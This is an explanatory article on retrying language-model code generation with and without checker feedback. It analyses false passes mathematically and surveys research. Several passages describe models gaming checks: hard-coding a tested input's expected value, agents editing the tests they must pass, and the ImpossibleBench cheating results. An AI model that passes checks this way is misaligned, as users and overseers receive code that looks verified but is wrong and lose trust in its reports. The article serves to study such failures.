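# Retrying with feedback as local search against a checker

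## Retry loops and what they send back to the model

In a retry loop, a language model attempts a task repeatedly until an attempt passes a test or the model runs out of attempts. Programmers use these loops mostly for code, because running a program is a quick way to test it, but they also work for database queries, web pages, and prose graded by a second model. Some loops only repeat the original request, while others add the error messages, failed tests or comments from earlier attempts. Adding this feedback seems like an obvious improvement because it discards less information, but a model that sees why its attempts failed may drift towards outputs that pass the test without doing the task.

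For example, someone asks a coding model for a Python function `median(xs)` that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers and leaves the list unchanged. The system has two tests: `median([3, 1, 2])` must equal 2, and `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` must equal 2.5. The model's first attempt sorts a copy of the list and returns the element at position `len(xs) // 2`. For the three-element list, this is the middle value, so the first test passes. The four-element list has two middle values, 2 and 3, but the function returns 3, so the second test fails. The system can now resend the original request without mentioning the failure, or it can paste the code and the failure into a new prompt and ask for a repair.

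The *generator* is the language model or agent that produces attempts. The *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects an attempt, such as unit tests, a compiler, a scoring script or a grading model. A *threshold loop* stops at the first attempt the checker accepts, or when the budget runs out. *Independent resampling* retries from the original prompt, with no trace of earlier attempts or their results. A *feedback-conditioned retry* includes information from the checker about earlier attempts in the prompt, usually with the attempts themselves.

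Suppose the next attempt passes both tests. It could be a correct program that averages the two middle values when the list has even length, which is a *genuine pass*. It could also be a *false pass*, a program that the checker accepts although it does not do the intended task. For example, it might compute the mean, which happens to equal the median for both tested lists. It might keep the faulty code and add a line above it that returns 2.5 whenever the list is `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. Or it might compute the median correctly but sort the caller's own list in place, which the request ruled out and neither test checks.

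The mean and the special case are also *checker-specific exploits*, false passes that depend on features of this checker and would fail another sound check of the same task. A test on `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, whose median is 2.5, catches both, since the mean is 4 and the special-cased program still returns 3. The program that sorts in place would pass that test and any other that compares only return values, so its success doesn't depend on these particular lists. "Exploit" doesn't imply intent, so the definition still applies when a generator produces the mean because it mixed up two kinds of average.

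### Why passing is weaker than being right

A program can pass a test suite and still be wrong, because the suite checks only some inputs. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines unit tests as a set of input–output pairs (i₁, o₁), …, (i_K, o_K), and a program P passes when P(i_k) = o_k for every k from 1 to K. This condition doesn't constrain P on any other input, so an unlimited number of programs can pass. For example, if you change a correct median function's output on any untested list, it still passes. If the tests are correct, every correct program passes, and any other program that passes is a false pass. More tests rule out some false passes, but others remain as long as any input is untested.

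Test coverage, the usual measure of a suite's thoroughness, does not guarantee that the suite will reject wrong programs either. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for coding models in conversation, distinguishes suites with full coverage from those with partial coverage, which can miss faults in untested code. But coverage measures only which parts of a program the tests execute. The two median tests execute both the odd-length and even-length branches of a correct solution, yet they also accept a program that returns the mean.

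Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*, put the point in terms of reward. They split the value of an attempt into two parts,

r = r_obs + r_hid,

where r_obs is the observable part, the fraction of tests that pass, and r_hid is the fit between the attempt and what the user actually had in mind, which the model knows only through the task description. They then bound the expected shortfall of a feedback loop against the best possible solution, summed over T attempts. One term of the bound grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall it contributes shrinks as the model learns from running code. The other term is TΔ, where Δ is the expected loss that remains even with complete knowledge of r_obs, and no quantity of test results removes it. The derivation treats rewards as Gaussian and the model as an approximately ideal sampler, so it is better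 as an account of where the loss comes from than as a forecast of its size.

Experiments by Menet and colleagues fit this account. On a set of quantum-programming tasks, a Qwen3 model wrote its own tests and revised its code against them for ten rounds. Its pass rate on those tests climbed, but its accuracy on the benchmark's reference tests rose only 3.2 percentage points above the first round. When the researchers added a plain-language description of the reference tests to each task, with examples where possible, the gain in accuracy was 7.1 points.

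In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write up to six tests per problem and revise its code until it passed them. The *false-pass share*, the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong, was 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. On MBPP, the loop solved 77.1% of problems, fewer than the 80.1% GPT-4 solved with a single attempt. The tests also rejected correct programs, which made up 40% of the programs that failed on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues prefer this error to a false pass, because a wrongly rejected program can survive into the next round, whereas a false pass ends the loop. That preference makes sense for any threshold loop. The false-pass share also depends on how often the generator writes correct programs.

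### What the loop can send back

Han and colleagues write the feedback-conditioned retry as

C_{t+1} = M(x; C_t; Ω_t),

where M is the generator, x the problem description, C_t the current program and Ω_t the feedback on it. Independent resampling drops the last two arguments and calls M(x) afresh. What goes into Ω_t is up to the designer, and the table runs from least to most for the failed median function. Every message below the first row would normally arrive together with the failed code.

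| What the loop sends back | The message after the failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The original request: "Write a function median(xs) that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers and leaves the list unchanged." |
| A pass/fail bit | "The code is wrong. Please fix it." |
| A score | "The code passed 1 of 2 tests." |
| The failing input | "The code gives a wrong result for median([4, 1, 3, 2])." |
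| The expected value | "median([4, 1, 3, 2]) returned 3; expected 2.5." |
| A written critique | "For lists of even length the code returns the upper of the two middle values. Return their average instead." |

The wording of the pass/fail message comes from *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as its plainest kind of feedback. The message shows the failed attempt and marks it wrong but gives no diagnostic information. This makes it a useful control, or *placebo feedback*, for experiments on whether the diagnosis in richer messages helps.

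The score is usually the fraction of tests that pass, although a grading model can supply any number. A generator that receives the failing input still has to work out the right answer from the request. When the message includes the expected value, the generator already has that answer. This is the first message in the table from which a generator could copy the 2.5 used in the special-cased program.

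A written critique can come from a person, a second model or the generator itself, and its content varies widely. Han and colleagues simulate a novice critic and an expert one. The novice mostly restates the error messages in prose, sometimes with wrong advice. The expert is a model that sees both the generated code and the reference solution, so its comments can draw on the full answer. They checked that these comments did not leak the solution's code.

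The table therefore orders messages by what they can contain, which is a poor predictor of how much they help. Lalonde and colleagues gave GPT-4o one attempt to repair each faulty Python program. It repaired 50.2% with comments from a smaller model that imitated a human reviewer, 57.5% with only the pass/fail message, and 60.4% with the output of failed tests.

Compiler messages are hard to place in this order. They can locate a syntax or type error precisely, but they don't identify logic errors, and the median function would produce no message because it runs. Some checkers also don't produce the detail that a designer might want to pass on. The Java tasks that Lalonde and colleagues took from an existing benchmark came with simple assertion scripts that returned only pass or fail. The researchers had to convert these scripts to a standard test framework that reports failures before they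 could send any test feedback.

### Stopping at the first pass, or keeping the best

Choosing what the generator sees is a separate design decision from choosing which attempt the system returns. The main alternative to a threshold loop is best-of-N sampling. *Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) describes this as drawing N independent attempts and keeping the one that a verifier (the paper's word for a checker) scores highest.

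When the checker only passes or fails attempts, a threshold loop and best-of-N give results of about the same quality. All accepted attempts tie, so choosing one at random gives the same expected mix of genuine and false passes as taking the first, though the threshold loop stops sooner. With a graded score, a threshold loop returns the first attempt above the bar, however narrowly it passes, while best-of-N returns the highest-scoring attempt, even if part of that score is undeserved.

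Either rule also works with feedback. Chen and colleagues combine feedback with a threshold. In their code-translation experiments, the model revises until all the tests pass or it runs out of turns. Chakraborty and colleagues propose keeping the best attempt instead. Each new prompt contains the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts so far and instructs the model to improve on the first and avoid the mistakes of the second. A new attempt replaces the best one only if it scores higher.

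Menet and colleagues measured both choices with Qwen3 on a hard set of Python tasks that call on many external libraries, again using tests that the model wrote for itself. A random attempt was correct 27.4% of the time. After ten rounds of feedback, the last attempt was correct 33.1% of the time. Making ten independent attempts and selecting the one that did best on the self-written tests reached 35.4%, and combining feedback with selection reached 36.2%. On those tasks, independent attempts plus selection achieved most of the combined system's gain without sending anything back to the model. Feedback did better on a set of programming puzzles whose descriptions already included worked examples, reaching 72.1% compared with 25.1% for independent attempts plus selection.

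### From three papers in 2023 to coding agents

Automatic program repair predates conversational language models, and earlier systems had already fed compiler errors to neural networks trained to fix them. Three papers from the spring of 2023 did this by prompting alone.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to write a draft, criticise it, and revise it. Each revision prompt includes all previous drafts and criticisms, and the experiments ran for at most four rounds. In one example, the model sums the numbers from 1 to N with a loop, comments that this is slow, and replaces the loop with the formula N(N+1)/2. The method has no outside checker, which limited its gains on mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and its accuracy moved from 74.8% to 75.0%.

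Reflexion added an evaluator. After a failure, a model turns the bare result into a written lesson, and the prompt for the next attempt includes the last few lessons. In a text-based household game, an agent that had picked up a mug but failed to find the desk lamp wrote a note to look for the lamp first, and succeeded on its second attempt.

Self-Debugging, a method from Chen and colleagues, relied more directly on running the code. On a C++-to-Python translation task with ten visible tests per problem, adding test results and the model's own explanation of its code to the prompt raised the accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, from 80.4% to 92.5%. On MBPP, the researchers showed the model one test and withheld two for the final evaluation. The withheld tests serve as a *held-out check*, which is a test of the output whose contents and results never reach the generator during the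 loop.

In 2026 the loop is the ordinary way of working with a coding agent. Anthropic's *Best practices*, in the documentation for its agent Claude Code, advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite or a build. Claude then works, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until it passes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a similar cycle of editing, running tools, observing results and repairing failures. Both are threshold loops that include feedback by default. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt for each new turn of a conversation includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. To get an independent resample, a user would have to open a fresh session and also restore the files, since the failed code would otherwise remain.

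The agent can often edit the tests as well, which gives it a cruder way to pass. *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page from Anthropic's training course, has users write and commit a failing test before the repair, then block the agent from changing it. Locking the test file stops the agent from rewriting the checker, but the mean and the special-cased median would both still pass, so the page's description of such a test as "proof the bug is gone" is too strong.

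*From Failing to Passing* (2026) points out that most of these systems take a failed test as a sign that the model implemented the specification wrongly, when the specification itself may have led the model away from what the developer intended.

There is little doubt that retrying with feedback raises success rates, but it is less clear why. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) took 32 of the problems that its models had failed most often and returned runtime errors and failed test cases over repeated attempts. All four models in the experiment improved substantially on their single-attempt performance. But several attempts will usually beat one even without feedback, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra attempts.

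## Independent resampling: more attempts from the same distribution

Independent resampling separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of feedback. Every attempt has the same chance of passing, so basic probability theory is enough to calculate how a longer loop changes the outputs.

### One task with fixed rates

Let g be the probability that a single attempt is a genuine pass, and b the probability that it is a false pass. The checker then rejects an attempt with probability 1 − g − b. Since the attempts are independent, it rejects n attempts in a row with probability (1 − g − b)ⁿ, and a threshold loop with a budget of n attempts ends in an acceptance with probability

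1 − (1 − g − b)ⁿ.

Some of those accepted outputs are wrong. For the loop to return a false pass at attempt k, the checker must reject the k − 1 attempts before it, and attempt k must be a false pass. The probability of that is (1 − g − b)ᵏ⁻¹ × b. The probability of returning a genuine pass at attempt k is the same expression with g in place of b. At every k, then, false and genuine passes occur in the ratio b to g, and the false-pass share is

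b / (g + b).

This expression does not depend on the budget n. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the equivalent result for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. In the notation used here, the probability of returning a correct output is g/(g + b) × [1 − (1 − g − b)ⁿ]. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability approaches g/(g + b) but never exceeds it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the same limit. With unlimited resampling, the expected correctness of the accepted output converges to the checker's precision, the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct.

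Suppose g = 0.05 and b = 0.001. The chance of an acceptance is 41% with 10 attempts and 99% with 100, but the false-pass share is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, in both cases. Going from 1 attempt to 100 raises the chance that the loop returns a false pass nearly twentyfold, from 0.1% to almost 2%. The chance that it returns a genuine pass rises by the same factor, from 5% to 97.5%.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on b relative to g, so a weaker generator can have a much higher share with the same tests. If g falls to 0.005 while b stays at 0.001, one accepted output in six is wrong. Allowing a thousand attempts would raise the chance of accepting an output above 99%, but one in six accepted outputs would still be wrong.

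These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that g and b stay fixed for the task. Independent resampling meets both assumptions by construction. Retries with feedback may not, because g and b can change from one attempt to the next. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) excludes such retries from a similar model for that reason.

### A mix of tasks

Real loops run on many tasks, and the share can then rise with n. In one example, half the tasks have g = 0.5 and b = 0.005. The other half are impossible for this generator, so g = 0, but b is still 0.005.

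| Attempts allowed | Solvable tasks accepted | Impossible tasks accepted | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 50.3% |

Each task follows the constant-rate model exactly, and the generator learns nothing. The loop finishes nearly all the solvable tasks within ten attempts, mostly with genuine passes. After that it works on the impossible tasks, which it can only pass falsely. False passes are therefore more common among late acceptances, and they make up 84% of the outputs that the checker first accepts on the tenth attempt.

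The share of false passes after one attempt is the average of b divided by the average of g + b, so tasks that pass easily count the most. With an unlimited budget, every task with any chance of acceptance counts equally, and the share becomes the average of b/(g + b) across tasks. The share rises with more attempts when the tasks that take longest to pass also have the highest share of false passes, which is usually the case. But if some tasks have tests so weak that almost any program passes, their false passes come on the first attempt, and the share can fall afterwards.

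If a larger share of a feedback loop's passes are false at attempt 50 than at attempt 5, that alone is not evidence that the generator has learned from the feedback, because independent resampling could produce the same rise. To attribute the rise to feedback, an experiment has to either run both kinds of retry on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, or track the share within individual tasks, where it would stay flat under resampling.

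Difficulty varies this much in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Software agents show a similar pattern. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 systems in the public records.

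Bae ran the mixed-task case on stored independent samples, mainly from small models on hard mathematics and programming problems, with simulated checker errors. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers and the budget averaged 16 attempts per problem, most of the hopeless problems left the pool with a wrong answer. This is consistent with a simple calculation that gives an impossible problem a 56% chance of a false pass within 16 attempts at that error rate. The models solved only 1% to 9% of these problems per attempt, so even with a 5% error rate, false passes were about as common as correct answers.

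The same thing happens when developers use resampling to collect training data. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a larger sampling budget makes very hard problems more likely to contribute a passing solution, and passes on those problems are more likely to be false. The extra data therefore comes disproportionately from the problems where the checker is least reliable, even though the larger budget doesn't change the probability that a passing solution to a given problem is false.

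### The ceiling measured on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for models of that period. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as the held-out check. A program that passed the first set and failed the second counted as a false pass. They drew at least 200 independent samples per HumanEval task from each model, and 50 per MBPP task. If the larger suites also miss some errors, the actual false-pass shares are higher than those measured.

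For each model, they compared the accuracy of a single attempt with the accuracy it would reach with unlimited attempts. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy also had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and the relationship was close to a straight line across several model families. This weakens the hope that resampling would let a cheap model match an expensive one. Suppose 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and a strong model writes a correct program 85% of the time on its first attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, the weak model can be right at most 80% of the time, because a fifth of its accepted programs are wrong. Several of the models tested fell short of a single GPT-4o attempt even with an unlimited budget.

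Test quality varied widely across tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks than overall. Stroebl and colleagues had removed tasks where the evidence against a program was doubtful, including 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the larger suite. They traced most of those failures to a fault in the suite. Some of the remaining false passes are also debatable, since a few task descriptions don't state what the function should do with an empty list.

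Iyengar repeated the analysis in 2026 on the same stored HumanEval and MBPP samples, and added 80,403 newly executed programs for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The "false-positive rate" rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two measures have different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accept, b/(1 − g), whereas the false-pass share is the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong, b/(g + b).

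Both patterns can hold at once. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, its b is 0.0135 and its false-pass share is 12%. If a strong model is right 87% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, its b is about 0.04 and its false-pass share is only 4%. The strong model makes few mistakes, but the tests miss a large part of them, probably because its wrong programs are nearly right. A checker's error rate therefore depends on the generator and needs to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

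The false passes look like ordinary bugs. In one HumanEval task, which is to return the positive numbers in a list, a program from the model CodeGen-6B converted each number to an integer first. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the larger suite, which included decimals such as 0.5. Another program, which had to sort number words such as "three" and "one", dropped duplicates. Both are checker-specific exploits, although the models had seen no test results when they wrote them. Because some programs like these appear without feedback, researchers who find them in a feedback experiment have to show that they are more common than under resampling.

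### Why the best number of attempts was often small

If a false pass is no worse than no answer, a larger budget can only hurt a threshold loop by using more compute. Stroebl and colleagues considered the case where a false pass is worse, for example because someone deploys the buggy code. They gave each genuine pass a reward of 1, each failure to find a passing program 0, and each false pass a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. For each number of attempts, they averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the stored samples, ignoring the compute used.

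With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning that using the model did more harm than good. Across the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

The constant-rate model alone can't explain a best budget of five attempts. With a penalty of c, another attempt at an unsolved task is worth g − cb on average. That value is the same at every attempt, so the best policy is either to continue indefinitely or never to start. An optimum between these extremes requires the odds to worsen as the loop goes on. They do worsen in a mix of tasks, because each rejection makes it more likely that the current task is hard.

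Stroebl and colleagues formalise this with two types of task, using values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their formulas give the following chances for each attempt, assuming the tests have rejected all earlier ones.

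| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a genuine pass | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13% | 22% |

A single rejection nearly doubles the probability that the task is hard, and from the third attempt onwards a false pass is more likely than a genuine one. If a false pass does as much harm as a genuine pass does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the loop should stop after one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the loop shouldn't start.

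The false-pass share still rises from 16% after one attempt to 28% with unlimited attempts, even though no task in this calculation is impossible. The effect requires only that tasks differ in difficulty; the impossible tasks in the earlier example make it easy to see.

I would treat the specific numbers as historical, since they describe old models on short problems with thin tests. Even then, results varied by model. As the number of attempts grew, the false-pass share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, whose optimal number of attempts was much larger when the penalty for a false pass was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The underlying rule carries over better: another attempt is worth making only while the chance of a genuine pass exceeds the chance of a false one multiplied by its relative penalty.

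### When the tests themselves are faulty

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) report the most optimistic results for resampling. They measured *coverage*, the fraction of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, coverage with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Each attempt was a complete agent run in which the model used tools to search and edit the code, without access to the other attempts.

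A solution counted as correct if it passed the test suite, so the 56% includes any false passes. Stroebl and colleagues note the same problem with their own benchmarks, where using the original tests both to accept programs and to score them would have hidden the errors they found.

Brown and colleagues found two other kinds of error in the tests. In 34 of the SWE-bench Lite problems, or 11.3%, the test suite was flaky, so the same code passed on one run and failed on another. For 30 of these, the benchmark's reference solution sometimes failed. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the model's patches didn't specify an order, and passed only when the items came out in the order the test expected.

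Retrying makes this kind of lucky pass more likely. If the generator keeps producing a patch that passes one run in ten, a loop of 22 attempts has a 90% chance of accepting it. To reduce this risk, Brown and colleagues ran flaky suites 11 times and took the majority result. The overall trend was similar when they left out the 34 problems with flaky tests, so those tests don't account for the rise in coverage.

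The tests also rejected correct programs. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had a supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, automatically generated tests used inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as zero where the number must be positive.

Stroebl and colleagues, like Shinn and colleagues, regard wrong rejections as less serious than false passes. But wrong rejections lower g, which raises the false-pass share if b stays the same. In the first worked example, tests that reject half of the correct programs raise the share from 2.0% to 3.8%. If a test rejects nearly every correct program, the generator can pass a solvable task only with a wrong program.

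Repeating a check helps when its errors are random, as with flaky tests, but much less when it makes the same mistake each time. Iyengar examined eight language models that had judged answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4%. The extra calls changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. The judges' errors overlapped less on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. There the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 attempts per question it raised final accuracy by 4.8 points.

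## When a retry becomes a step of local search

The constant-rate formulas don't cover retries with feedback. A feedback loop looks more like *local search*, which makes each new candidate by changing an earlier one. *Hill climbing* is local search that moves towards candidates with a higher score.

Suppose a lock has the four-digit code 7294 and shows how many digits of a guess are in the right place. The guess 1234 scores 2. A hill climber changes one digit at a time and keeps the change only if the score rises, so it discards 5234, which also scores 2, and keeps 7234, which scores 3. If it works through the positions in order, it needs at most 36 changes to open the lock, whereas random guessing takes 10,000 attempts on average. The climber is faster because the score rises with each correct digit, before the lock opens. On a lock that shows only whether it has opened, all wrong codes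 score the same, so the climber can't tell whether a change has brought it closer to the code.

A loop that revises its last attempt is local search, but it isn't always hill climbing. A plain threshold loop continues from the newest attempt even if it is worse than the one before. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), which treats code generation as an optimisation problem, calls this "line search" and notes that it cannot return to an earlier solution after a bad change. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a loop that is closer to hill climbing because it keeps the best attempt so far.

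### The next attempt as a random draw

A language model samples its output, so each retry is a random draw, written with the symbol ~. Under independent resampling, the draw depends only on the task x:

C_{k+1} ~ p( · | x).

In a feedback-conditioned retry, it also depends on the last attempt, C_k, and the checker's message about it, Ω_k:

C_{k+1} ~ p( · | x, C_k, Ω_k).

Many loops put the whole history in the prompt, so all earlier attempts and messages appear after the bar. Menet and colleagues argue that this history should help because training data contain many sequences that run from a description through failed attempts to a solution, such as the commit histories of software projects. A model trained to continue these sequences learns what tends to follow a given failure. If some of the sequences end in a change that merely silenced a test, the model learns that continuation too.

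The stopping rule is the same as before, and only the distribution of the next attempt changes. In the median example, the original request doesn't include the list `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, so the chance that the model writes a special case for it is practically zero. The message "median([4, 1, 3, 2]) returned 3; expected 2.5" gives the model the input and the expected output, which are all it needs to write one. But the message also makes a genuine repair more likely, because it shows that the program fails on a list of even length.

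### Letting the rates change

Let g_k be the probability that attempt k is a genuine pass, and b_k the probability that it is a false pass, given that the checker has rejected all earlier attempts. The loop reaches attempt k with probability

S_k = (1 − g_1 − b_1) × … × (1 − g_{k−1} − b_{k−1}),

and returns a false pass there with probability S_k × b_k. The false-pass share after n attempts is the sum of S_k × b_k from 1 to n, divided by the sum of S_k × (g_k + b_k).

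The table applies this to a single task with eight attempts. In every row, g starts at 0.05 and b at 0.001. The growth rates are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| How the rates change with each retry | Accepted | Genuine passes | False passes | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay constant | 34.2% | 33.5% | 0.7% | 2% |
| g stays constant, b doubles | 49.9% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 34% |
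| g grows by half, b by a fifth | 98.2% | 97.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

When b doubles, the checker accepts half the runs instead of a third. All the extra acceptances are false passes, and there are slightly fewer genuine passes than with constant rates, because false passes end some runs that would have succeeded later. Someone who saw only the checker's results would wrongly conclude that the feedback had helped.

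Most of the harm comes from later attempts. After four attempts the share is only 7%, but from the seventh attempt a false pass is more likely than a genuine one. b can't keep doubling for long, since it would exceed 1 at the eleventh attempt.

In the last row, both rates rise, but g rises faster, so the share instead falls to less than half its constant-rate value. A case against feedback therefore has to show that it makes false passes more likely relative to genuine ones, not just more likely. The comparison has to be within the same task, since a mix of easy and hard tasks can raise the overall share without any feedback.

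### The argument in four premises

The claim that feedback leads a loop towards false passes rests on four premises:

1. The checker accepts some false passes.
2. Its messages contain information about how to satisfy it.
3. The generator uses that information.
4. By that route, an exploit is easier to reach than a genuine solution.

If all four hold, b rises relative to g, and the false-pass share ends up higher than under independent resampling.

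**The checker gives some false passes.** Refuting this for a particular checker would require showing that everything it accepts does the task. Proof checkers come close to meeting that standard. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) had models write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, given the system's definitions and axioms, so b is near zero unless the formal statement misrepresents the intended theorem.

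Ordinary test suites are much weaker. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, for example by changing a correct expected value from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the written task, so every pass was a false pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-repair tasks in which they had changed one expected value, but only 2.9% of the single-function tasks altered in the same way.

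False passes are also common when agents try to improve a program's score over many rounds. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an early study of such loops, with separate evaluations held back from the agent. The visible score improved without any gain on the held-back evaluations in 73.8% of optimisations of GPU code and 46.8% of those on algorithmic problems. These figures support the first premise, but they don't show how much of the problem came from the feedback.

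**The messages contain information about how to satisfy the checker.** This condition fails if a message, such as placebo feedback, doesn't help predict which outputs will pass, beyond ruling out the one just rejected. In a threshold loop, a retry happens only after a rejection, so a pass/fail message is always "fail" and adds nothing to the fact of the retry. A message with an expected value gives much more information.

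**The generator uses the information.** A generator isn't using a message's content if its next attempts stay the same when the message is replaced with a placebo or a message about another problem. Li and Li ran this test on two models, showing each its own failed proof. Qwen3.6-27B solved 18 of 167 problems with no compiler error in the prompt, 27 with a similar error from another problem, and 40 with the correct error. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 14 of 137 problems without the error and 12 with it. The premise held for Qwen3.6-27B, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B showed no sign of using the error.

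Experiments on small code models give little support either. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found no measurable benefit from test output over a placebo in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The messages quoted failing inputs and expected values from the same suite that decided whether a program passed, so successfully copying those values would have raised the pass rate. However, the suite was large, which makes it hard to satisfy one value at a time. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), also on small code models, facts from running the code offset the harm of showing the failed program, but the result only matched independent resampling.

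**An exploit is easier to reach than a genuine solution.** Running retries with and without feedback on the same tasks would refute this premise if the false-pass share were no higher with feedback. The premise is probably false for the median function, where averaging the two middle values takes about as much code as adding a special case. On a harder task, a genuine repair might require a different algorithm, while a special case still takes one line. The premise should therefore hold more often as tasks get harder for the generator.

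It holds automatically when the test is wrong and rejects correct programs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an incorrect expected value or an out-of-date test can push each revision further from the correct behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with several submissions and feedback on the failed tests. Averaged over their models, the pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on the original software tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible versions. The impossible versions had more failures to begin with, and feedback turned about 7% of them into passes, compared with about 15% on the original tasks.

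Neither figure establishes whether the premise is true. The impossible tasks have no genuine solution to find instead of the exploit, and some passes on the original tasks may be false. The experiment also didn't test independent resampling with the same number of submissions, so part of both increases could come from the extra tries.

### Hard cases

Feedback-conditioned retry and local search usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Whether a retry is feedback-conditioned depends on what the prompt contains, while whether it is a step of local search depends on how the new candidate is made.

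| Loop | Feedback-conditioned? | Local search? |
|---|---|---|
| A restart that carries over a summary of failures | Yes | Usually not |
| An agent that runs the tests many times within one "attempt" | Yes, within the attempt | Yes, within the attempt |
| Fresh attempts with the tests visible from the start | No | No |
| A population revised by a model that never sees the scores | No | Yes |

A restart with a summary leaves the failed program out of the new prompt but includes notes on what went wrong, so the model writes the next program from scratch. All four premises can still hold, because a note such as "must return 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]" is enough for the model to write a special case for that input. Li and Li tested a loop that kept earlier compiler errors and omitted the failed proofs. Over 64 attempts, neither of the two models tested did clearly better with this loop than when retrying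 with no memory.

The form of the notes can matter a great deal. Menet and colleagues had to shorten their test reports, which soon became too long for the prompt. On their programming puzzles, accuracy was 72.1% when they appended a summary of each report and 60.6% when the model kept rewriting a single set of notes. On their hard library tasks, rewriting was better by about one point.

A person can also carry the information over. If a developer reads the failed test, opens a new session and adds "remember lists like [4, 1, 3, 2]" to the request, the retry is conditioned on feedback even though the software kept no history.

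A coding agent may edit a program and run the tests twenty times before it submits. If each attempt starts from a clean copy of the project and the original request, the attempts are independent, and the constant-rate formulas apply with g and b describing a whole attempt. But b then already includes any exploits the agent found through its own test runs. An experiment that compares "resampling" with "feedback" by counting submissions would therefore have feedback in both conditions. A sound comparison has to count the messages that reach the generator.

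The tests the agent runs also matter. If it writes its own, the inner loop searches for programs that pass those tests, and a program that exploits them may fail the final checker.

When **tests are visible from the start**, the generator can read the expected values before its first attempt, so b may be high from the beginning and stay there. This describes much of the cheating that Zhong and colleagues measured. Their agents could read the test files, and a single submission was enough for the 33% average on impossible tasks. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. A high false-pass share in a system with open tests is therefore weak evidence about retrying. To show an effect of retrying, the share would have to rise from one attempt to the next.

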